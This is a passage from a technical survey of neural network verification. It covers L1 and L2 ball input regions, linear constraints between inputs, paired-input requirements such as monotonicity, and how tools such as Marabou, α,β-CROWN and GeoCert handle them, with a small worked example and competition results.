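Tsay and colleagues tested L1 balls on 100 test images from CIFAR-10 and 100 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. For each image, they picked a wrong label at random and computed the largest amount by which the wrong label's score could exceed the correct label's score anywhere in the ball. If this maximum is negative, no input in the ball gives the wrong label a higher score than the correct one.

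The experiments compared the standard program, which has one binary variable per ReLU unit, with a version that sorts each unit's inputs into groups and adds constraints for every group to tighten the relaxation. Each query had a one-hour time limit, and the average times cover only the queries that every version solved.

| Network | L1 radius | Standard: solved | Standard: average time | Two groups: solved | Two groups: average time |
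|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 50 | 5 | 100 | 58 s | 100 | 43 s |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 50 | 10 | 97 | 432 s | 98 | 270 s |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 100 | 2.5 | 92 | 525 s | 100 | 285 s |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 100 | 5 | 38 | 1,587 s | 59 | 588 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.25 | 68 | 1,100 s | 86 | 619 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.5 | 2 | 2,293 s | 16 | 1,076 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2 layers of 100 | 5 | 62 | 1,982 s | 69 | 1,083 s |
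| CIFAR-10, 2 layers of 100 | 10 | 23 | 2,319 s | 28 | 1,320 s |

Many queries took longer than an hour even with only 200 hidden units, although the region's constraints are all linear. This is partly because Tsay and colleagues computed the maximum itself, which is harder than verification, where the solver can stop once it has determined the maximum's sign. Their tests on boxes did stop early, so the results for the two shapes are not comparable.

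Finding the smallest misclassifying change was harder still. With two groups, they solved 93 queries for the MNIST network with two layers of 50 units, but only 13 for the network with two layers of 100.

Yuan and colleagues worked on the same minimisation problem with a system in which a language model generates and revises optimisation programs. On networks with 40 inputs, 160 hidden units and 20 outputs, the standard program solved 71 of 100 queries within ten minutes each, averaging 69.5 seconds. The best program the system found solved 86, averaging 21.4 seconds. It uses the p_i and m_i described above but also has separate lower and upper limits for each ReLU unit, which may account for much of the gain.

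*On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) also uses L1 as the default norm in its tests. In a binarized network, every weight is −1, 0 or 1 and every hidden unit outputs one of two values. Kim and Luedtke trained nine such networks on MNIST, with two to four hidden layers of 100 to 500 units, and looked for the largest L1 ball they could verify around each of ten images.

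The method first looks for units that cannot change state anywhere in the region. In the first layer, this takes only a short calculation. All non-zero weights have the same size, so it does not matter which pixels change, and the largest gain is the smaller of the budget and the total room left in the pixel range. If this does not settle the query, the method looks for pairs of units in later layers that cannot take certain combinations of states, such as both on.

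On 445 queries with a one-hour limit, these additions raised the number solved from 376 to 431 and cut the average time from 212 to 25.5 seconds. The average verified radius was 7.35 for a network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 units, and 3.88 for the largest network. An older approach, which solves a separate program for each wrong label, reached 0.64 on the largest network.

For the network with the L1 radius of 7.35, Kim and Luedtke also verified infinity-norm balls with an average radius of 0.032. An infinity-norm ball of that radius allows a total change of about 25 across the 784 pixels, but no pixel can change by more than 0.032. The L1 ball allows less than a third of that total, but it includes images in which seven pixels have gone from black to white. Neither region contains the other, so each must be verified separately.

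## Regions with linear constraints between inputs

Boxes and L1 balls are polytopes, which are bounded regions with flat faces. Any polytope can be written as Ax ≤ b, where each row of the matrix A and the matching entry of b form one linear inequality. Users need this form when they know how some inputs depend on others.

| What the user knows | Constraints |
|---|---|
| The average x1 of a set of readings never exceeds their maximum x2 | x1 − x2 ≤ 0 |
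| Two thermometers in one room differ by at most half a degree | x1 − x2 ≤ 0.5 and x2 − x1 ≤ 0.5 |
| The loads on a power grid add up to a known total T | x1 + … + xn ≤ T and −x1 − … − xn ≤ −T |

A solver given only separate limits on each input may return a counterexample that cannot occur, such as one in which the average exceeds the maximum.

Such constraints also arise when the user states conditions on quantities other than the network's inputs. In an example from *Efficient Compilation to Neural Network Solvers* (2024), the network's inputs are x0 = a0 + a1 and x1 = a0 − a1. The user's condition a0 > 0 then becomes 0.5(x0 + x1) > 0, which involves both inputs. If a0 and a1 each range from 0 to 1, the network's inputs range over a tilted square with corners (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1). The square has half the area of its enclosing box.

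A fixed total, as in the power grid example, makes the region flat, so a random point in the enclosing box almost never lies in it. Rounding also causes trouble, because floating-point loads may add up to T only approximately and VNN-COMP 2026 allows no tolerance on inputs. The user can avoid the problem by having the first layer compute the last load as T minus the others, which leaves only inequality constraints.

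### The small network with one corner cut off

On the square, the example network f(x) = ReLU(x1 + 2x2) + ReLU(2x1 + x2) reaches 5 only in a small triangle near (1, 1), where x1 + x2 is at least 5/3. Suppose the user knows that x1 + x2 never exceeds 3/2. Adding this constraint removes the corner that contains all the violations and leaves a pentagon. On the pentagon, f is largest where both units are on and f equals 3(x1 + x2), so its maximum is 4.5 and the requirement f < 5 holds.

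The triangle relaxation can prove this. On the pentagon, x1 + 2x2 is smallest at (−1, −1), where it is −3, and largest at (0.5, 1), where it is 2.5. By symmetry, the other unit has the same range. The upper edge of each triangle is then y ≤ (5/11)(z + 3), and adding the two gives

f(x) ≤ (15/11)(x1 + x2) + 30/11

Since x1 + x2 is at most 3/2, the bound is about 4.77, which is enough.

The enclosing box gives looser limits. Each input can reach 1 when the other is at most 0.5, so the smallest box around the pentagon is the whole square, and the ranges go back to [−3, 3].

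| Limits for the hidden units | Region in the last step | Upper bound on f | Proves f < 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed (exact maximum) | Pentagon | 4.5 | Yes |
| [−3, 2.5], from linear programs | Pentagon | 4.77 | Yes |
| [−3, 3], from the enclosing box | Pentagon | 5.25 | No |
| [−3, 3], from the enclosing box | Square | 6 | No |

A solver has to use the linear constraint between inputs twice, once for the hidden units and once for the outputs. The first use would take a lot of computation in many bound propagation tools, because a network has far more hidden units than outputs.

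### Linear programs and multipliers

For a box or an L1 ball, the dual norm gives the maximum of a linear function c·x directly. A general polytope has no such formula. The maximum is still at a corner, but which corner depends on how the inequalities interact, and there may be too many corners to list.

One option is again to solve two linear programs for each hidden unit, or up to 600 for an ACAS Xu network. Branch and bound would have to repeat these solves for every subproblem.

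A multiplier is often cheaper. Take x1 + 2x2 on the pentagon. Every point there satisfies 1.5 − x1 − x2 ≥ 0, so adding β times this quantity, for any β ≥ 0, can only raise the function:

x1 + 2x2 ≤ (1 − β)x1 + (2 − β)x2 + 1.5β

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear function, and its maximum over the square has a closed formula:

|1 − β| + |2 − β| + 1.5β

The upper bound is 3 for β = 0, 2.5 for β = 1 and 4 for β = 2. All three are valid, and the best possible bound is 2.5, which matches the linear program's optimal value, as the duality theorem of linear programming guarantees. A solver that stops at a suboptimal β gets a looser but still valid bound.

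With one constraint, the bound is piecewise linear in β and bends only where a coefficient becomes zero, here at β = 1 and β = 2. A solver can easily find the best β by sorting these points and picking the best one. With m constraints there are m multipliers, and the search becomes harder.

### Solvers based on linear programs and star sets

Solvers built on the simplex method can accept a polytope with little change, because each inequality between inputs becomes another row in a table that already holds the network's weights. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes a successor to the 2017 solver by Katz and colleagues. The newer solver represents equations and inequalities as general objects, and uses separate objects for ReLUs and other non-linear functions. A mixed-integer program also takes the extra rows directly. The computing time depends on the number of linear programs to be solved rather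 than on the encoding.

Star sets carry the constraints through the network with the set itself. A star set contains every point of the form

c + α1v1 + … + αmvm

where c is a fixed centre, the v's are fixed directions and the coefficients α satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Any polytope can be written this way, with the inputs themselves as coefficients. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook by Aws Albarghouthi, lists ImageStars, the version for convolutional networks, as another representation of polyhedra.

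A fully connected or convolutional layer changes the star's centre and directions but leaves its inequalities unchanged. When a ReLU unit's input z could be positive or negative, an exact method splits the star into one part with the added inequality z ≥ 0 and another with z ≤ 0, where the unit's output is set to zero. An approximate method keeps a single star and adds a new coefficient for the unit's output, constrained by the three inequalities of the triangle relaxation.

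For the pentagon, the exact method produces four stars, one for each activation pattern. The maximum of f is 4.5 on the star with both units on, 1.5 on each star with one unit on, and 0 on the star with both units off, so the query is verified.

Zonotopes, which CORA and PyRAT use, have the same form as star sets, but each coefficient ranges independently from −1 to 1. A zonotope is therefore the image of a box under an affine map, and the closed formula for boxes still gives its bounds. The formula does not generally apply to star sets, because their coefficients can constrain one another.

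Three entrants in VNN-COMP 2026 rely mainly on star sets: nnenum, NNV and NNV's Python successor, n2v. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV first samples inputs in search of a counterexample, then tries progressively tighter approximations, and runs the exact method only if these fail. The exact method can also return the complete set of violating inputs, which on the plain square would be the whole triangle near (1, 1).

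Most of the competition's evidence on these tools comes from queries whose input regions are boxes. On ACAS Xu, nnenum verified all 139 queries that hold, NNV verified 130, and n2v verified 80. The method verifies fewer queries than α,β-CROWN on larger networks. For example, NNV verified 93 queries on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN.

Ladner and colleagues also list Clad, a "constrained abstract domain" that NeuralSAT's developers published in 2026. An abstract domain is a family of shapes that a verifier uses to enclose sets of values. NeuralSAT entered only the regular track, so its results provide little evidence about constraints between inputs.

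### Clipping a box with linear constraints

α,β-CROWN works with boxes and closed formulas, which suit graphics processors. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, describe how the tool can use linear constraints without giving these up.

"Complete clipping" keeps the box and finds multipliers for the constraints, as in the calculation for x1 + 2x2. With several constraints, it optimises one multiplier at a time, holding the others fixed. This may stop short of the exact maximum, but the bound remains valid. In a comparison with Gurobi, which was limited to ten simplex iterations per problem, a round of clipping took 0.0028 seconds and a round of linear programs took 2.47 seconds. The mean errors were similar, at 0.00085 for clipping and 0.0007 for Gurobi.

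"Relaxed clipping" shrinks the box instead. For each input, a closed formula gives the furthest value that the constraint permits when all the other inputs take their most favourable values. This doesn't shrink the box around the pentagon, because the constraint permits x1 up to 1.5 − (−1) = 2.5 and the square already limits it to 1. But if the solver cuts the square at x2 = 0.75, the constraint requires x1 ≤ 0.75 in the upper part, so clipping removes the strip where x1 > 0.75.

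Linear constraints can come from computed bounds as well as from the user, because a bound that fails to settle a query still limits where violations could be. For the pentagon, the bound over the enclosing box was f(x) ≤ 1.5(x1 + x2) + 3, so f can reach 5 only where x1 + x2 ≥ 4/3. Since neither input exceeds 1, both must be at least 1/3, and the box can be clipped to that range. On this smaller box, both ReLU units are always on, so f is exactly 3(x1 + x2). The user's constraint then limits f to 4.5, which verifies the query after one round of clipping, without any splitting.

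Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on three competition benchmarks that α,β-CROWN solves by cutting the input box. In the runs shown in the table, relaxed clipping follows each cut, so both halves inherit the constraints of the original box. Of these benchmarks, LSNC concerns controller stability, and NN4Sys concerns networks used in databases and video streaming systems.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
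|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.15 million subproblems, 281 s | 2.56 million, 150 s | 1.53 million, 169 s |
| LSNC | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| NN4Sys | 4.44 million, 1,581 s | 2.30 million, 1,166 s | 2.14 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always produced the fewest subproblems, but on NN4Sys it took more than twice as long as relaxed clipping. The number of verified queries rose from 138 to 139 on ACAS Xu and stayed the same on the other two benchmarks. The gains were larger on a control problem with a flying robot. The tool could not finish this problem in three days without clipping, but it finished in about 58 hours with relaxed clipping and about 22 hours with complete clipping.

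The search generated all these constraints, within regions that began as boxes or involved a curved condition. The algorithms also accept constraints from other sources, so they should work for a user's polytope, but the measurements do not show how much they would help there.

### Requirements that compare two inputs

Some requirements concern two runs of the same network. For example, a loan model should not lower an applicant's score when income rises and everything else stays the same. Only a pair of inputs can violate this requirement.

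Formal methods researchers call such a requirement a hyperproperty. In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue use hyperproperties to express requirements over all potential inputs. They do this because local robustness covers only small regions around known data, and a deployed network will probably encounter inputs far from those regions.

Placing two copies of the network side by side turns such a requirement into an ordinary query. The combined network takes both x and x', 2n inputs in total, and returns f(x) and f(x'). The relation between x and x' becomes part of the input region.

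| Requirement | Region, in addition to the limits on x and x' | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | x_i ≤ x'_i for every i | f(x) > f(x') |
| Global robustness | −d ≤ x_i − x'_i ≤ d for every i | f(x) and f(x') differ by more than e |
| Dependency fairness | x_i = x'_i for every i except a protected attribute | x and x' get different classes |

Every condition on the inputs is linear, so the region is a polytope in 2n dimensions. When n = 2, the monotonicity rows of A are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), and the matching entries of b are 0. The combined network is still piecewise linear, so the query stays within linear arithmetic.

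A workable global robustness requirement for a classifier limits how much the scores can change between close inputs, as in the table, or exempts inputs near the decision boundary. Requiring equal labels for all close pairs would fail for any classifier that uses more than one label on a connected region, because inputs on opposite sides of the boundary can be arbitrarily close.

Some monotonicity queries need only one copy of the network. One VNN-COMP benchmark, on the remaining life of aircraft components, compares shifted inputs with a given data point, where the network's output is a known number. Seven tools solved all 62 of the benchmark's queries, some of which test requirements other than monotonicity.

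### Monotonicity of the small network

The output of the running example network never decreases when an input rises, because all the network's weights are positive. The paired query is whether the square contains two points x and x' with x1 ≤ x'1 and x2 ≤ x'2 for which f(x) > f(x').

The enclosing box of this region drops the relation between x and x' and allows every pair of points in the square. The difference f(x) − f(x') can then reach 6, at x = (1, 1) and x' = (0, 0), so a requirement that holds on the original region fails on the box.

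Keeping the constraints and applying the triangle relaxation to both copies lowers the bound to 3, but the true maximum is 0. The relaxation is loose even when x and x' are the same point. At x = x' = (0, 0), it allows each ReLU unit in the first copy to return 1.5 and each one in the second to return 0, although two copies of the same network must return the same values for the same input.

Splitting both copies on their activation patterns solves this exactly, with up to 4 × 4 = 16 linear programs. For a network with k undecided units, using two copies raises the maximum number of patterns from 2^k to 2^(2k).

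Tracking the difference between the two runs works better. Xu, Singh and their co-author do this at every layer with an abstract domain called DiffPoly. For the small network, x' − x has no negative entries, so each hidden unit's input is at least as large in the second run as in the first. A ReLU never reverses that order, so both units' outputs are also at least as large in the second run, and f(x') ≥ f(x) follows without any splitting.

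The same reasoning gives a bound for global robustness. If no input changes by more than 0.1, x1 + 2x2 and 2x1 + x2 each change by at most 0.3. A ReLU never enlarges a change, so f changes by at most 0.6. This bound is exact, since f rises from 0 to 0.6 between (0, 0) and (0.1, 0.1). The triangle relaxation, applied to separate copies of the network, gives a bound of 3.3.

In larger networks with weights of mixed signs, the differences can be positive or negative after the first layer, and their bounds usually grow from layer to layer. Difference tracking then needs branch and bound as well.

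For global robustness, substituting x' = x + s also turns the region into a box in x and s, with each s_i in [−d, d], and an extra linear layer computes x'. The box is slightly too large because x' may leave the permitted range by up to d. A proof that the property holds over the box is therefore still valid, but a counterexample needs to be checked to see whether its x' is in the permitted range. The substitution works less well for monotonicity, because each s_i could be as large as the width of the range, which could put x' far outside it.

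### Which tools accept these queries

Parsers for version 1.0 of VNN-LIB differed, so benchmark designers could not count on tools to read sums of inputs.

The LinearizeNN benchmark is about an aircraft taxiing controller, and its requirement compares the network's output with a linear function of the inputs. Its designers cited the limits of VNN-LIB and added a connection that copies the inputs to the output, followed by a linear layer that evaluates the comparison, so the input region could remain a box. Nine tools solved all 60 queries in 2026.

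The same method can encode the pentagon by giving the small network a second output equal to x1 + x2. The query is then whether some input in the square makes the first output at least 5 and the second at most 3/2. This query has the same answer as the original, but a tool that bounds each output separately cannot settle it, because each condition can be satisfied on its own.

For paired queries, users of version 1.0 had to merge two networks into one file. Roy and colleagues object that this prevents solvers from sharing bounds between the copies and means that the verified file is not the deployed one. In version 2.0, a query can declare a second network as equal to the first. For the small network, monotonicity looks like this, with the eight limits on the inputs left out:

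```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))

(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (<= X[1] U[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

A query can also declare two networks "isomorphic", which presumably means that they have the same structure but may have different weights. That would suit comparing a network with its retrained version.

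VNN-COMP 2026 had two benchmarks with linear constraints between inputs, both based on ACAS Xu and available only in version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues do not describe either, but the benchmarks' names suggest that one tests monotonicity and the other compares pairs of isomorphic networks. Each has 50 queries, averaging about 100 seconds per query.

| Tool | Isomorphic: verified | Isomorphic: counterexamples | Monotonic: verified | Monotonic: counterexamples |
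|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 | 0 | 47 |
| NNV | No result | No result | 0 | 50 |

The monotonicity results don't measure how well the tools prove properties, because every query has a counterexample. Four of the five tools found all of them. The isomorphic benchmark is more informative. A pair of ACAS Xu networks has ten inputs and 600 ReLU units, and halving every side of the input box would produce 1,024 parts, compared with 32 for a single network. Even so, α,β-CROWN settled all 50 queries. CORA verified 137 of the 139 ordinary ACAS Xu properties that hold, but only 28 of the 46 that hold in this benchmark.

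PyRAT came second in this benchmark, although it found none of the four counterexamples. Its developers attribute its ranking to "relational" zonotopes, which track dependencies between inputs and between networks.

Few tools support these regions yet. All 13 entrants appear in the results for the ordinary ACAS Xu benchmark, but only five appear in the results for the monotonic one. Some of the others did not enter the monotonic benchmark, and SobolBox reads only version 1.0 files.

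### When the region is empty

Suppose a user makes a sign error and adds the constraint x1 − x2 ≤ −3 to the square. On the square, x1 − x2 is never below −2, so no input satisfies the constraint. The solver finds no counterexample to f < 5 and correctly reports "unsat". It would report the same for f > 5 or any other requirement.

Contradictory constraints are easy to spot in a box because some input's lower limit is above its upper limit. In a polytope, the contradiction may involve several inequalities that each look reasonable. For example, x1 + x2 ≥ 0.5 and x1 + x2 ≤ −0.5 can each be satisfied on the square, but not together.

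Zhou and colleagues give a quick test for a single constraint on a box. It checks whether the smallest possible value of the constraint's left-hand side exceeds the limit. The test detects the sign error, where −2 is greater than −3, but it detects no problem when applied separately to the other two constraints.

Branch and bound often creates subproblems with contradictory assumptions about ReLU units. No input satisfies these assumptions, so the solver should discard the subproblems as settled rather than report an error. It will treat a query with an empty input region the same way unless the tool checks the original region separately.

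Before querying the network, a user can check that the region contains at least one point by solving a single linear program with the constraints Ax ≤ b and no objective. In VNN-LIB, the user can instead delete the assertions about the outputs and run the query again, and the answer should be "sat". For a paired query with only the monotonicity or global robustness constraints, any permitted x with x' = x lies in the region.

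A slightly larger linear program also detects regions that are almost empty. It looks for the largest t such that a ball of radius t fits inside the region:

maximise t subject to a_i·x + t‖a_i‖ ≤ b_i for every row a_i of A

The Euclidean norms ‖a_i‖ are constants, so the constraints are linear. The region is empty if the largest t is negative and flat if it is 0, which is expected when the inputs have a fixed total. For the pentagon, the largest t is 1.

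Neither program detects when a region has plenty of room but is in the wrong place. To catch this error, the user can check whether recorded inputs from normal operation satisfy the constraints.

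## L2 balls and the step to quadratic constraints

An L2 ball of radius r around x0 contains every input whose Euclidean distance from x0 is at most r:

(x1 − x0_1)² + … + (xn − x0_n)² ≤ r²

Because the L2 norm squares each change, one large change uses up more of the limit than many small ones with the same total. In an MNIST image with 784 pixels, a ball of radius 0.25 allows one pixel to change by 0.25, or all 784 to change by about 0.009 each, just over two brightness levels. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) notes that most verification research has focused on the infinity-norm, although the L2 norm matters for changes that people cannot see.

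### Why no list of linear inequalities equals the ball

The boundary of a polytope consists of finitely many flat faces. In two or more dimensions these faces contain line segments, but a sphere contains none, because the midpoint between two points on a sphere always lies inside it. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on the unit circle, for example, and their midpoint (0.5, 0.5) has a squared distance of only 0.5 from the centre. So no polytope equals the ball. (In one dimension the ball is just the interval from x0 − r to x0 + r, which is linear.)

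The disc has no exact description in linear arithmetic, even with extra variables or case distinctions. Extra variables shorten the description of an L1 ball, but eliminating them from a finite list of linear inequalities always leaves another finite list. Case distinctions produce a union of finitely many polytopes, whose boundary is still made of flat pieces.

### What a simplex-based solver loses

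The 2017 solver by Katz and colleagues and its successor Marabou keep a table of linear equations, so its rows cannot contain squared variables. Each simplex step multiplies rows by constants and adds them.

With added variables s1 and s2, the disc could be stored as the row s1 + s2 ≤ 1, but the equations s1 = x1² and s2 = x2² would have to sit outside the table, as the ReLU constraints do. Splitting a ReLU into two cases makes it linear because it has two straight pieces, whereas every part of a parabola is still curved however often the solver splits the range of x1. In 2020, Fromherz and colleagues wrote that neither solver supported the L2 norm.

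The solver also loses its method for proving that an "unsat" answer is correct. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extended Marabou to write such a proof as a tree. Each branch point is a ReLU split, and each leaf is a set of linear constraints that no input satisfies. Farkas' lemma, a result about linear inequalities, guarantees that some weighted sum of these constraints is an obvious contradiction, so the leaf only has to store the weights.

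In one example, the weighted sum is the equation −2x1 + 2x2 − b = 0, where x1 is at least 2, x2 is at most 1 and b is at least 0. The left-hand side cannot exceed −2, so the equation has no solution. A small, separate program can check this without relying on the solver.

On 113 ACAS Xu queries that Marabou had verified, the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, and the checker rejected only 77 of them. The SMT solver cvc5 then confirmed that those 77 leaves had no solution, so the rounding errors had invalidated some proofs without changing any of Marabou's answers. Writing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) still builds each leaf's proof from linear constraints alone.

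This scheme fails for a ball because a weighted sum of the linear constraints does not include the quadratic constraint x1² + x2² ≤ 1, and without that constraint the leaf may well have solutions.

### One activation pattern is still easy to decide

Leaving linear arithmetic sounds like a large step, but with a single ball the decision hardly gets harder in theory. Once the activation pattern is fixed, the sign conditions and the negated requirement are linear and define a polyhedron Ax ≤ b. Limits such as the pixel range simply add rows to A. The ball contains a violation with this pattern exactly when the polyhedron comes within distance r of x0. To find out, a solver can look for the nearest point:

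minimise (x1 − x0_1)² + … + (xn − x0_n)² subject to Ax ≤ b

The squares are now in the objective and all the constraints are linear, so this is a convex quadratic program. The solver uses the radius only at the end, when it compares the minimum with r².

If the data are rational, so is the nearest point p. Some of the inequalities hold with equality at p. Write them as Cx = d, leaving out redundant rows. Then p is also the nearest point to x0 in the flat set Cx = d, and a formula gives it:

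p = x0 + Cᵀ(CCᵀ)⁻¹(d − Cx0)

The formula uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, which turn rational numbers into rational numbers. The squared distance is therefore rational too, and the solver can compare it with r² exactly, without taking a root. If no inequality holds with equality, p is x0 itself.

The nearest point can also be found efficiently in theory. Kozlov, Tarasov and Khachiyan (1980), in *The polynomial solvability of convex quadratic programming*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm. Ye and Tse (1989), in *An Extension of Karmarkar's Projective Algorithm for Convex Quadratic Programming*, state that it takes O(L²n⁴) arithmetic operations, where n is the number of variables and L is the length of the data in bits. They add that the ellipsoid method it uses is too slow to compete on most real problems. Later interior-point methods run in polynomial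 time and are also practical.

The number of activation patterns remains the main obstacle, as it is for a box. Verification over a box is NP-complete, so every violation has a short certificate checkable in polynomial time. For a ball, the activation pattern is such a certificate, because checking it takes one quadratic program. Ball queries are therefore also in NP, but nobody has proved this for arbitrary systems of polynomial constraints.

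### The small network on the disc

Checking whether the running network f(x) = ReLU(x1 + 2x2) + ReLU(2x1 + x2) can reach 5 involves four quadratic programs.

| Units that are on | Nearest point to the centre with f ≥ 5 | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (5/6, 5/6) | 25/18 ≈ 1.39 |
| Only x1 + 2x2 | (−5/3, 10/3) | 125/9 ≈ 13.89 |
| Only 2x1 + x2 | (10/3, −5/3) | 125/9 ≈ 13.89 |
| Neither | None, because f = 0 | |

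With both units on, only 3x1 + 3x2 ≥ 5 holds with equality, and the formula gives p = (3, 3) · 5/18. With only the first unit on, the nearest point is where the line x1 + 2x2 = 5 meets 2x1 + x2 = 0, because at (1, 2), the nearest point on the first line, the second unit is also on.

The smallest squared distance is 25/18, which is more than 1, so the disc contains no violation and the query is verified. The same calculation shows that the requirement holds around this centre for every radius r below about 1.179 and fails for every other r.

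A solver could instead maximise f over the disc. The maximum is 3√2, or about 4.243, at (1/√2, 1/√2). This lies between the diamond's 3 and the square's 6, and because it is below 5, the verdict is the same. But 3√2 is irrational, so a solver that calculates with fractions cannot store it. The distance version avoids this problem, and if the disc contains a violation, it always returns one with rational coordinates.

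This guarantee depends on having one ball and otherwise linear constraints. The region defined by x² ≤ 2 and x² ≥ 2 contains only √2 and −√2, so a solver that returns only rational numbers cannot give an exact counterexample in it. The constraint x² ≥ 2 excludes the inside of a ball, which makes the region non-convex, so the argument about the nearest point no longer applies.

### A checkable proof for each leaf

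The nearest point also gives a way to repair the Farkas proofs. Suppose a leaf's nearest point p is further than r from x0, and let c = p − x0. Then c·(x − x0) is at least ‖c‖² throughout the leaf and at most r‖c‖, which is smaller, throughout the ball. Any rational β between these two bounds gives a linear inequality, c·(x − x0) ≤ β, that holds everywhere in the ball and fails everywhere in the leaf.

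In the example, the leaf with both units on requires x1 + x2 ≥ 5/3. On the disc, x1 + x2 is at most √2, so x1 + x2 ≤ 3/2. These two inequalities are contradictory, and an ordinary Farkas proof can finish the argument. The checker's only new task is to confirm that (3/2)² is at least 2.

Isac and colleagues already let a proof contain lemmas, which are bounds that follow from a fixed list of rules built into the checker. Their rules concern ReLUs, but a rule for this inequality would fit the same design. But each leaf may need its own inequality, so the solver cannot replace the ball with a list of inequalities fixed at the start.

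### Mixed-integer programs with a quadratic constraint

A mixed-integer program can keep its on/off switches for the ReLU units and add the ball as one more constraint, which makes it an MIQCP. Kim and Luedtke reuse the variables u_i from the L1 encoding and replace the limit on their sum with a limit on the sum of their squares:

u_1² + … + u_n² ≤ r²

In preliminary tests they found this faster than squaring the differences directly, although it describes the same set.

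Optimisers handle the quadratic constraint in two main ways. One is to keep it and solve every subproblem with an interior-point method for second-order cones, the sets of the form ‖x‖ ≤ t. The other is to first solve a linear program without it. If the solution lies outside the ball, the optimiser adds a linear inequality that excludes that solution but no point in the ball, then solves again.

One cut is enough on the running example. Over the enclosing square, the linear program for the pattern with both units on has its maximum of 6 at (1, 1), which is outside the disc. The tangent in that direction gives the constraint x1 + x2 ≤ √2, which rounds up safely to x1 + x2 ≤ 3/2. Adding this constraint cuts one corner off the square and leaves the pentagon on which f is at most 4.5.

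According to Kocuk (2019), in *Rational Polyhedral Outer-Approximations of the Second-Order Cone*, an interior-point method is typically faster for a single problem without integer variables. Linear programming has the advantage in branch and bound, which solves a long series of almost identical problems, because each linear program can start from the previous one's solution.

Kim and Luedtke tested L2 balls on their binarized network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 units, again with and without the additions that fix units and rule out pairs of states. The table covers 22 queries, and unsolved ones count as one hour, the time limit.

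| Program | Solved | Average time | Average number of subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12 | 1,216 s | 9,844 |
| With fixed units | 22 | 9.3 s | 0.8 |
| With fixed units and pairs | 22 | 10.3 s | 0.7 |

An L2 perturbation of radius r changes a first-layer unit's input most when it is spread evenly over the pixels that affect the unit. If the unit has k non-zero weights, its input can change by at most r√k, or slightly less where pixels reach the end of their range. Fixing units made the program about 130 times faster, and most queries needed no branching. On a larger set of 49 queries, the pairs also helped, raising the number solved from 35 to 42.

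### Solvers for non-linear formulas

SMT solvers for non-linear real arithmetic, such as Z3 and cvc5, accept the disc constraint unchanged. Their complete methods build on cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which divides space into cells in which no polynomial in the query changes sign. These solvers can return irrational solutions exactly, for example by storing √2 as the root of x² − 2 between 1 and 2. In the worst case, though, the number of cells grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables, which rules out networks of useful size.

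A general solver may still be useful for small parts of a query. Isac and colleagues point out that SMT solvers are very ineffective on whole networks, yet cvc5 settled each of the 77 rejected leaves, all of them linear, in under 20 seconds. A leaf with one added ball is still convex and might also be manageable, but their experiments did not include any.

dReal, another solver for non-linear formulas, decides queries up to a tolerance δ that the user chooses. It answers either "unsat", which is exact, or "δ-sat", which means that the query has a solution if every constraint is loosened by up to δ. With δ = 0.001, it would have to answer "unsat" to the question of whether f can reach 5 on the disc. If the question were whether f can reach 4.243, it could answer "δ-sat", because the true maximum of 4.2426 falls short by less than the tolerance. So the user can rely on a positive answer from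 dReal but has to check a reported violation.

### Searching outward from the centre

Two older methods use the geometry of the activation patterns directly. Each pattern corresponds to a polytope in the input space, and neighbouring polytopes usually differ in the state of a single ReLU.

Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019) present GeoCert in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*. The algorithm starts in the polytope that contains x0, computes the distance from x0 to each face and puts the faces in a queue, nearest first. Then it repeatedly takes the nearest face, enters the polytope behind it and adds that polytope's faces to the queue. When the nearest face in the queue is part of the decision boundary, its distance is the exact robustness radius. Computing each distance requires solving a quadratic program under the L2 norm and a linear program under the infinity-norm.

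Jordan and colleagues compared GeoCert with a mixed-integer program on two networks that distinguish handwritten ones from sevens. The table gives the average time per image to find the exact radius, across 128 images.

| Hidden layers | Norm | Mixed-integer program | GeoCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 50 and 10 units | Infinity | 0.95 s | 1.30 s |
| 10, 50 and 10 units | L2 | 4.03 s | 4.79 s |
| 20 and 20 units | Infinity | 0.69 s | 4.03 s |
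| 20 and 20 units | L2 | 5.83 s | 21.85 s |

On the same network, switching to the L2 norm made both methods about four to eight times slower. The mixed-integer program was always faster, but GeoCert gives a lower bound whenever the user stops it. On a network with three layers of 20 units, neither finished within five minutes, and GeoCert's bounds were better at that point. For one image, GeoCert had ruled out violations up to a distance of 2.25, compared with 2.0 for the mixed-integer program.

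Fromherz and colleagues sped up the search by avoiding the quadratic programs. Their method computes the distance to the hyperplane that contains a face rather than to the face itself. This takes little more than a dot product and runs well on graphics processors. The hyperplane can be much closer than the face but never farther, so the method cannot overlook a violation. In the small network, the line x1 + 2x2 = 5 is 2.24 from the centre, while the part of it that belongs to the pattern with only the first unit on is 3.73 away. If such a gap affects the decision boundary, the method may have to return "unknown".

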